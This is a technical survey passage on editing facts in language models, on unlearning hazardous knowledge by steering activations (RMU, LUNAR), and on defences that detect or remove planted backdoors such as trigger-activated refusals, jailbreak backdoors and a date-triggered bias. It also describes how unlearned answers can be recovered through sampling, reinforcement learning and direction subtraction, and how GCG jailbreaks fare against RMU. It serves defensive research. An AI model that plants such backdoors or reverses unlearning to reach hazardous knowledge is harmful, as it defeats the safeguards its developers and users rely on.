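The best-known value edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used activation patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. On 1,000 facts the model knew, adding noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the run without noise. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers.

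Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers respond to the subject's name by adding facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that later attention heads copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Restoring a single feed-forward output had almost no effect, so the recall seems to build up over many layers. ROME edits only one layer and doesn't delete what the others contribute, so its edit has to outweigh their contributions.

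### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues collect a feed-forward layer's coefficients in a vector $k$, which they call the key. The layer's individual values form the columns of a matrix $W$, so its output is $Wk$, which they call the value. In ROME, a key is thus the whole pattern of coefficients at one token, not the fixed weights of one memory. The edit has three steps.

1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, record the coefficients at the name's last token, and average them to get $k_*$. Meng and colleagues used 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.
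2. Choose the new value. With the weights frozen, use gradient descent to find a vector $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays what it was.
3. Change the weights so that the key returns the new value:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

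Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added matrix has rank one, so every memory's value moves along the same direction $\Lambda$, some further than others. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity may reveal which layer somebody edited. ROME is a clear case of an output edit because it doesn't change the weights that compute the coefficients, so the layer matches the subject exactly as before.

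### What C does

The matrix $C$ equals $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions ordinary keys occupy, and how heavily. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is already the best least-squares fit for these keys, then solve for the matrix that disturbs the fit least while returning $v_*$ for $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the formula gives

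$$W'k-Wk = g(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad g(k)=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The output for every key $k$ thus changes by a share $g(k)$ of the full change, and the share for $k_*$ is 1. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the directions that ordinary keys use most, which keeps the shares of common keys small.

A case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let $k_*=(1,0)$, and let the new value be $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda=(-1,1)$ and

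$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$, because it has no overlap with $k_*$. The key $(0.8,0.6)$ used to return itself and now returns $(0,1.4)$, so its output has changed by 0.8 times as much as the output for $(1,0)$.

Now suppose the text sample contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.8,0.6)$ nine times. Then $C$ is no longer the identity, and the shares change.

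| Key | Times in the sample | Share if $C$ is the identity | Share if $C$ comes from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1.02 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 9 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

The common key is now fairly safe, but the output for the rare key $(0,1)$, which the simpler update left alone, moves in the opposite direction by more than the full change. Summed over all eleven keys, the squared shares fall from 6.76 to 2.36. $C$ therefore limits the total damage on text like the sample but doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is protected. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such collisions.

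### Paraphrases and neighbouring facts

The same overlap explains why an edit also applies to paraphrases. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the key at the end of "Pierre Curie" doesn't depend on the words that follow. "Pierre Curie's area of work is" and "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" therefore retrieve the same altered output. Words before the name change the key, but usually only slightly, and the averaging in step 1 makes the edit less sensitive to them. The edit also partly changes the output for other subjects with similar keys, which is how it damages facts about them.

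Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they built. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for all edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer is still correct, the model favoured the old answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

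These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't show what the model writes. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then described him as working with "a fellow physician", and the edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

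A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because the second prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key. ROME edits one fact at a time, and its developers regarded it as a research tool, not a practical way to update a model.

### Thousands of edits

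MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, extends the approach to many facts at once. On GPT-J, its standard settings spread the edit over layers 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT balances the fit against damage to other keys. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the changes wanted in their outputs, the balance in one layer gives

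$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(\lambda C + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect existing keys. For a single fact, this equals ROME's update multiplied by $q/(\lambda+q)$, with $q=k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, so one layer always stops slightly short of the target.

MEMIT's developers reported that it handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches. But when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another, the model's recall of neighbouring facts got steadily worse. The same had happened with ROME, though MEMIT lost almost three times fewer of the earlier edits.

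*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the balance with a stricter rule. It finds the directions in which a sample of keys to be preserved has almost no component, and it allows the update to respond only to those directions. If $K_0$ holds the preserved keys and $P$ projects onto these directions, then $PK_0=0$, so an update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the layer's output unchanged for every key in the sample. ROME already gives such directions the most weight through $C^{-1}$, while AlphaEdit excludes all others. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate if they have small but nonzero components in these directions. In the two-dimensional example, no such direction would be left, so AlphaEdit could not make any edit.

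Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits and confirmed the main scores, then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of edited prompts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
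| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

At 5,000 edits, the models scored near 50%, which is what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give, so they had no consistent preference for either. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits had used up the empty directions. They couldn't tell whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

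At 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so protecting a sample of keys didn't protect the facts closest to the edits. The edited models also produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the original code for generating text, but replacing that code helped only the unedited models. They couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

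AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded and the score on neighbours fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 80.0%. It failed on Gemma 2 2B, possibly because this model rescales each feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, while the method assumes the edited output is added unchanged. It also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but that model scored close to chance even before editing, so the result is weak evidence about the edit.

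### When the old answer comes back

A successfully edited model can still return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. For example, they edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. It completed "The President of the United States is" correctly, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

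They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct returned to the old answer on their CounterFact-based test.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
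| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so these percentages don't measure how often edits fail in general. They do show that edits can score almost perfectly on the usual measures and still have this problem.

Xie and colleagues traced the reversal to two parts of the model. In the early layers, roughly 5 to 15, the prefix slowed the build-up of the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. This may be because the prefix changes the key at the subject and, by the formula for $g(k)$, a key that overlaps less with $k_*$ receives a smaller share of the edit. A Wikipedia summary is also much longer than the openings of 2 to 10 tokens that ROME averages over. Xie and colleagues didn't measure this overlap.

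In the late layers, certain attention heads then wrote the old answer into the residual stream at the end of the prompt. In the ROME-edited Llama model, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the researchers examined six such heads in layers 23, 24, 27, 30 and 31. Switching off the most prominent heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, but raised that of the new answer only from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore cause only part of the reversal.

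A finer analysis split each head's output matrix into separate directions. For one head in layer 27, the top five tokens for the most important 5% of directions included the old answer in 64% of cases and the new answer in under 5%. Xie and colleagues conclude that such heads contain the original knowledge. But each prefix contains or describes the old answer, so the heads could also be copying it from the prompt, as induction heads do. Tests with an unrelated name in the prefix would help distinguish these explanations. If copying is the main cause, part of the problem is how much the prompt influences the output relative to stored knowledge, and rewriting a stored value would not fix that.

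Xie and colleagues suggest two possible repairs, changing the weights of the late attention layers or steering their outputs, but they tested neither. Editing late attention alone isn't a promising substitute for ROME, since Meng and colleagues found that it led the model to repeat the new answer without applying it more widely. Other options are to change feed-forward keys instead of values or to train the new fact in many contexts, though either could create new side effects.

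### Steering a dangerous topic to noise

Fact editing needs a specific new answer for each question. To make a model unlearn a whole field, such as the biology behind weapons, researchers instead redirect its activations. The team behind WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, developed a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* analyse it and give its loss as

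$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\left\lVert h(x_F)-c\,u\right\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\left\lVert h(x_R)-h_{\text{orig}}(x_R)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after a chosen layer, $x_F$ is hazardous text to forget, and $x_R$ is ordinary text to retain. The first term pushes the state for hazardous text towards a vector of length $c$ in a fixed random direction $u$. The second term keeps the state for ordinary text unchanged. To satisfy both, the model has to distinguish the two kinds of text by that layer. RMU therefore depends on a working topic match and changes what the match leads to.

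Dang and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B at layer 7 with $c=6.5$, training layers 5 to 7. The questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% of them right.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge to near chance and scores on general knowledge by only 1.3 points. With the same $c$, though, it worked only in layers 3 to 10. Dang and colleagues observed that in later layers the state for hazardous text is already longer than 6.5, and that training did not move it. Their Adaptive RMU replaces $c$ with a multiple of the original state's length and works in most layers. Their explanation may be incomplete, because nothing in the first term prevents a long vector from becoming shorter. The retain term, which they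 weighted by 1,200, could also have kept the state from changing.

The main objection to RMU is that it disrupts the use of knowledge without deleting it. Training changed three layers, so whatever the other layers store about the topic is still in their weights. The random state also makes the model give wrong or nonsensical answers instead of clearly refusing.

One argument for RMU is its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GCG, a common attack, uses gradients to find a string of tokens that gets the model to answer. If every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same state $cu$, changing a token hardly changes what later layers receive, and the gradient almost vanishes. Dang and colleagues argue that this explains why GCG failed against RMU in earlier experiments. The tiny gradient is a good reason to expect GCG to work poorly, but it doesn't protect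 against attacks that change the weights or activations directly.

### Steering a topic to "I don't know"

LUNAR aims for a coherent refusal. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, collect prompts that the model already declines to answer, either because they are harmful or because they ask about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries. They compute the average feed-forward output in one layer for these prompts and for the questions to be forgotten. The difference is a vector $r$ that points from "can answer" to "cannot answer". In the form that *TULIP* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, gives, the loss is

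$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\left\lVert a(x_F)-a_{\text{orig}}(x_F)-c\,r\right\rVert+\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\left\lVert a(x_R)-a_{\text{orig}}(x_R)\right\rVert$$

where $a$ is the layer's feed-forward output and $c$ sets the size of the shift. Shen and colleagues shift by $r$ itself, so $c=1$. They train only the layer's value matrix, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. To choose the layer, they compare the resulting replies with model refusals and with unsuitable reasons such as "this is harmful", and pick the layer whose replies are closest to the first and furthest from the second.

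LUNAR was tested on three models with about 7 billion parameters that had first been taught PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts. ROUGE-1 measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the reply. In Llama 2 7B, the score fell to 0.007 on the contracts the model was meant to forget and stayed at 0.922 on the others. DPO, the strongest competing method on this dataset, scored 0.200 on the first group and 0.890 on the second. When asked when a forgotten contract took effect, the LUNAR model said it couldn't determine the date, but it named both companies correctly. On TOFU, which uses invented authors, LUNAR's advantage over DPO in Llama 2 was small.

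Shen and colleagues also trained a model that had never seen the forgotten contracts. It scored 0.341 on them because it guessed, and some of its guesses shared words with the right answers. A model that scores 0.007, far below that, is reliably refusing to answer, but it may still have the knowledge.

The researchers tried to bring the answers back. Rewording the questions raised the Llama score only to 0.019. Skipping the edited layers gave 0.117, and storing each weight in 4 bits gave 0.167. Subtracting $r$ from the activations had no effect in Llama or Gemma and gave 0.160 in Qwen2. The researchers suggest that refusals occupy a broad region of the activation space while a correct answer needs a precise state, so an inexact reversal fails.

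A 2026 test of LUNAR on Llama 2 7B, by contrast, recovered some of the forgotten answers. The unlearned model rarely gave one on the first attempt, but sampling each question many times produced a substantial minority of them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded replies matching the correct answers raised first-attempt recovery to more than half. That training mostly changed layers before the edited one, so the model reached the answer without setting off the redirection. Part of this gain could come from learning rather than recovery, since the reward carries information about the answers.

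Changing the activations gives cleaner evidence because the model gets no feedback about its answers. When the weights from before and after unlearning were both available, removing a single direction restored essentially all the forgotten answers. Removing a direction estimated from refused and answered prompts, without the original weights or knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed, still restored a little under half.

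The loss helps explain why one direction is enough. LUNAR adds the same vector to the output for every forgotten question. If some vector $w$ has a dot product of 1 with the keys of forgotten questions and 0 with the others, then

$$W' = W + c\,r\,w^{\top}$$

meets the objective exactly. This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, with $w$ as the detector and $r$ as the new response. The original output $Wk$ is still part of the sum, so subtracting the shift gives it back. RMU instead pushes all forgotten texts towards the same state, which removes most differences between them at that layer, and subtracting a constant can't restore those differences. LUNAR's ability to refuse while still naming the right companies probably depends on preserving exactly the information that makes it reversible.

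The two reversal experiments also differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Shen and colleagues subtracted the full vector from a version of LUNAR that edits several layers. In the later test, which edited one layer, about half the estimated shift worked best and stronger shifts produced garbage. That test covered only one model and one set of invented contracts, and the reinforcement learning needs somebody who can check the answers. Facts from pre-training, which many texts mention in different ways, may be harder or easier to recover.

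Spreading the redirection over more layers and directions, or training the model against recovery attacks while it unlearns, could make the redirection harder to reverse. Neither change would be enough if an attacker could still recover the original outputs by estimating and applying a set of shifts layer by layer. A simpler improvement is to sample many replies to each question before calling it forgotten. In the 2026 test, this revealed the leak before any attack on the weights.

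## How can the trigger itself be suppressed or removed?

After LUNAR is applied, the model can still recognize a forgotten topic, so the answers could return if someone undid the redirection. To disable a trigger, a developer can intervene earlier, at the prompt, the attention scores that pick out the trigger, the components that process it, or the internal signal that connects the match to the response. The methods differ in what the defender must know and in whether they repair the model or only correct it while it runs.

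| Where it acts | Method | What the defender needs | Type of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Filtering or paraphrasing | Nothing about the backdoor | Runs on every prompt |
| Attention scores | Realigning suspicious heads | A prompt that contains the trigger, even if nobody has labelled it, and some clean examples | Changes the weights |
| Feed-forward modules | Replacing early modules | Data containing the trigger and a measure of the response | Changes the weights |
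| Attention heads | Switching heads off | The trigger and the response | Can be made permanent |
| Internal direction | Subtracting a backdoor vector | The trigger and the response | Runs at every use |
| Internal direction | Suppressing shared features | Other known backdoors, a clean copy of the model and a sparse autoencoder | Runs at every use |

### Filtering the prompt

The least invasive defence cleans the prompt before the model reads it. A word checker can catch look-alike spellings, and a perplexity filter can catch rare words such as "cf" or an out-of-place sentence, because the text becomes more probable without them. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers responded by moving the trigger into the style or syntax of a sentence. One such attack, HiddenKiller, uses a certain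 grammatical structure as the trigger, so there is no suspicious word to delete.

Paraphrasing the whole prompt should disrupt a grammatical trigger, but is less likely to help when the trigger is part of the meaning, such as a mention of a particular country. The Gaperon trigger still worked after most reorderings of its three words and failed mainly when the words were broken up, so a paraphrase that keeps the words would probably not stop it. Jin and colleagues report no success rates for filters or paraphrasing. Filtering also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it protects only people who use the model through the filter.

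### Realigning attention

Jin and colleagues' own method is to look for attention heads that behave alike. They planted three backdoors in Llama 2 7B, measured how the generated tokens attended to the prompt in each head, and compared these patterns between heads by cosine similarity. Far more pairs of heads had nearly identical patterns when the prompt contained a trigger. For a backdoor triggered by a rare word, the top 1% of pairs had a similarity above 0.915 on clean prompts and above 0.992 on triggered ones.

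The researchers give each head $h$ a safety score that combines this similarity with the head's influence on the loss:

$$S_h = 1-\left[\alpha\,\max_{j\neq h}\cos(A^h,A^j)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right]$$

Here $A^h$ is the head's grid of attention weights, $G_h$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the head's output, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. Heads that score below 0.3 count as suspicious, and those that score above 0.7 count as safe. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.99 to some other head and half the maximum sensitivity scores $1-(0.693+0.15)=0.157$, so it counts as suspicious.

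They then freeze the weights of the safe heads and train the suspicious heads to reproduce the safe heads' average attention pattern. Finally, they briefly fine-tune the models on clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for the suspicious heads than for the safe ones, so that the backdoor doesn't return. The table shows the results for a backdoor that made two models refuse any request after "Current year: 2024".

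| Model and treatment | Attack success | Accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untreated | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Alignment only | 18.5% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.3% | 90.3% |
| Both | 11.4% | 88.1% |
| Mistral 7B, untreated | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Alignment only | 11.5% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.1% | 93.3% |
| Both | 8.5% | 94.1% |

In all twelve text-generation tests, the full method left attack success rates between 8.5% and 25.7%. That is a large reduction, but an attacker who can try a trigger several times would still often succeed.

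The alignment step comes closest of these methods to editing only the trigger, because it trains the heads' attention patterns directly, although it may also change some values.

It is less certain that the method finds the heads that match the trigger. Jin and colleagues believe that many heads converge on the trigger because it is the simplest cue to the answer. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) supports this for encoder models such as BERT, reporting that the trigger token dominates attention. But high similarity shows only that heads attend to the same tokens, not which tokens. A fixed refusal depends little on the prompt, so when a model is about to give one, many of its heads might attend to a default token such as the first one. In that case, the fixed response would explain the similarity.

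Using similarity to choose heads does have an advantage over PURE, an earlier defence that prunes heads that concentrate their attention on one token. In BERT sentiment classifiers, PURE reduced attack success to 17.0% for a rare-word trigger but only to 35.3% for HiddenKiller's grammatical trigger. Jin and colleagues' method reduced it to 11.2% and 15.7%.

### Replacing early feed-forward modules

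One of the first attempts to edit a backdoor's mechanism targeted feed-forward layers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to produce toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. Their "attack success rate" is the average toxicity probability that a classifier gave the model's output after the trigger, not a share of prompts. It was only 0.29, so the backdoor was weak even before editing.

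They replaced the output of one module at a time with that module's average output on text without the trigger. Replacing the feed-forward module in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention modules in layers 2 to 8 had less effect and never brought the rate below 0.23. Replacing either module in layer 1 made the model's output incoherent. Replacing the feed-forward modules in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the rate to 0.12.

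Lamparth and Reuel then replaced these two modules with very simple matrices. They recorded each module's outputs, found the directions $a_i$ in which the outputs varied most, and used

$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

with $r=2$. Adjusting the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ moved the rate between 0.07 and 0.19, which suggests that the replaced modules carried a good part of the backdoor. The loss on held-out text rose from 3.25 to 3.34, equivalent to about 9% more perplexity.

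The formula uses the same vector $a_i$ to read from the residual stream and to write to it. Lowering $\sigma_i$ therefore weakens the detection of a pattern and the reaction to it by the same amount, so the experiment can't show which one the backdoor depends on.

### Switching off attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, did similar work to Lamparth and Reuel's, but on attention heads in larger models instead of whole modules. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor changed the label of sports news to "World", another produced a fixed refusal, and a third, a jailbreak, made the model comply with harmful requests.

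To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts and patched this average into runs on clean prompts $x$. The effect of a head is the resulting change in the average probability per token of the planted response $y'$:

$$\text{effect}=P(y'\mid x,\text{patched})^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Using probabilities avoids having to generate a full response for every head. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts.

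| Model and backdoor | Attack success before | 16 heads off | 32 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The abstract states that switching off about 3% of the heads (32 heads) reduces attack success by over 90%, and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper, repeats the claim. This is true of only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2. In Qwen2.5, the fixed refusal was more frequent with 32 heads switched off than with 16.

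A replication makes the refusal results look even worse. The LessWrong post *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* repeats the fixed-refusal experiments on new prompts. Counting only the exact refusal, its author got a similar rate for Llama 2 with 32 heads off, 65%. But 58 of the 256 replies contained a variation such as "We are sorry". The rate was about 99% when a second language model judged the replies and counted every refusal, so the ablation had mostly changed the wording. The post is a course project on one type of backdoor, but its author checked 280 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found about 95% of them correct.

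### Did the ablation remove the match?

The changed wording also suggests that Llama 2 still recognised the trigger after the ablation. Attack success rates alone don't show whether this is true for the other backdoors, because setting a head's output to zero removes the effect of its attention weights and its values together. The head may have found the trigger itself or just passed on a signal from earlier layers.

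Yu and colleagues' ranking probably favours heads of the second kind, because it measures what a head contributes at the last token of the prompt. A head that assembles the trigger's words may do so at the trigger itself, many tokens earlier. For the fixed refusal in Llama 2, patching one head in layer 30 raised the response's probability per token by about 20%, and few layers remain after that to do anything but write the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns of a similar problem in a model with a trigger for French, where features in late layers can score highly because they help to write French, even when intervening on them doesn't control the backdoor.

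A cleaner experiment would run the model on a real trigger and on a fake one with the same number of tokens, then combine the attention weights from one run with the values from the other. As an invented example, suppose a head gives the real trigger a weight of 0.9 and the fake one 0.1. With a weight of 1, the real trigger's value would add 10 to the logit of the planted response, and the fake one's would add 2.

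| Attention weights from | Values from | Added to the response's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | Real trigger | 9 |
| Real trigger | Fake trigger | 1.8 |
| Fake trigger | Real trigger | 1 |
| Fake trigger | Fake trigger | 0.2 |

Swapping out either the attention weights or the values from the real-trigger run removes most of the effect, so this head both detects the trigger and passes on information specific to it. If the head instead gave both triggers a weight of 0.9, swapping the attention weights would leave the full effect of 9, while swapping the values would still cut it to 1.8. The head would then attend to the same position for both triggers, and an earlier component would have detected the real one.

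Kamath and colleagues ran half of such a test on ordinary text when they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" but kept the values. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Lamparth and Reuel did anything comparable with a backdoor. The fake triggers that Lasnier and colleagues wrote for the Gaperon models would suit such a test.

Another check would be to look for the trigger signal after the ablation. Yu and colleagues had trained classifiers that distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90–100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards, but they don't report applying them to the ablated models. This test would also need a control with fake triggers, because almost any added phrase is detectable in the early layers, whether or not the model has learned to respond to it.

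### Subtracting the trigger's signal

If several heads pass on the trigger's signal, it may be simpler to cancel their combined output. Yu and colleagues added up the average outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at the last token in a single layer. At the best layer, attack success fell to between 0% and 4.7% in four of the six cases. In the other two, both in Qwen2.5, it fell to 25% for the fixed refusal and only to 56% for the jailbreak. Vectors built from random heads had little effect. Adding the backdoor vector on prompts without the trigger produced the planted response 27–100% of the time.

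The vector worked best in early and middle layers and did almost nothing after layer 27, so it seems to represent an intermediate signal that later layers turn into the response. It doesn't simply raise the probability of the response's words at the end. Subtracting the vector in layer 16 doesn't change anything the model computed in earlier layers, including any recognition of the trigger. The subtraction is therefore closer to an output edit than to a trigger edit, although it can keep the signal from reaching the layers that produce the response.

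Here too, the replication found that most of the apparent success was a change of wording. It compares the share of good answers after the subtraction with the share the model should give without a trigger:

$$\text{behavioural attack success}=1-\frac{\text{good answers after the fix}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

For Llama 2, the two shares were 30.5% and 65.6%, which gives 54%, although the exact refusal had almost disappeared. For Qwen2.5, the result was 72%. The choice of layer also changed. Layer 20 looked best for Llama 2 when judged by the exact refusal, but 69.5% of the replies at that layer were another fixed sentence, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20.

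Subtracting a constant vector also has a drawback when the defender doesn't know which prompts contain the trigger. If the trigger adds $v$ to the normal residual stream state $h$, subtracting $v$ restores $h$ on prompts with the trigger but leaves $h-v$ on prompts without it. The defender needs either a way to detect the trigger or evidence that the shift is harmless on ordinary prompts. Neither the paper nor the replication reports such evidence.

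### Features shared by different backdoors

Yu and colleagues needed examples of the trigger to compute their vector. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried to avoid this by looking for features that different backdoors share. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored copy, decomposed both residual streams with a sparse autoencoder, and ranked the features by how much they differed between the two models. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: a jailbreak, a fixed threatening reply, and a lock that makes the model useless without a password. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

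They then tested these features on backdoors they had not used in the selection, suppressing one feature at a time by steering against its direction. The table shows how much this reduced attack success for three of the five.

| Backdoor | F33881 | F25828 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 30% |
| Unsafe advice when a country is named | 79% | 81% | 65% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% | 0% |
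| Wrong sentiment label, by direct weight editing | 42% | 5% | 3% |

Suppressing F33881 reduced all of these backdoors, which is good evidence that they share some of the same mechanism. But the most effective feature to suppress varied by backdoor, so a defender would need to know which kind was present to choose it. None of the five features stopped the password lock on triggered prompts, probably because its trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it.

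Features that respond to several unrelated phrases can't be what matches any one phrase. Mahmoud and colleagues think these features switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, in which case they would come after the match, like Yu and colleagues' vector. Some of the overlap could also come from fine-tuning in general, since Khilar found that unrelated harmless fine-tunes change largely the same tokens. Comparing the backdoored models with harmlessly fine-tuned ones, as well as with the original, would have tested this.

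The steering results also need a check on what the model wrote instead of the planted response, because even a garbled reply counts as a success if the planted response is gone. Conversely, a general-purpose direction meant to capture misaligned behaviour produced the wrong sentiment label on every clean prompt, which suggests that disturbing the model easily produces this label.

The researchers found a backdoor that the shared features do not reliably affect. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli content and dates in 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. Given a 2027 date, the model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is the best. Only two features controlled this bias, both specific to Hebrew and Israel.

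The same kind of internal features can also be used to filter prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features most affected by the jailbreak and applied it to the other backdoors. They report AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). The six models' averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. These averages include the jailbreak itself and exclude the weight-edited backdoor, which scored 0.52. A filter this weak would miss many triggers or block many ordinary prompts.

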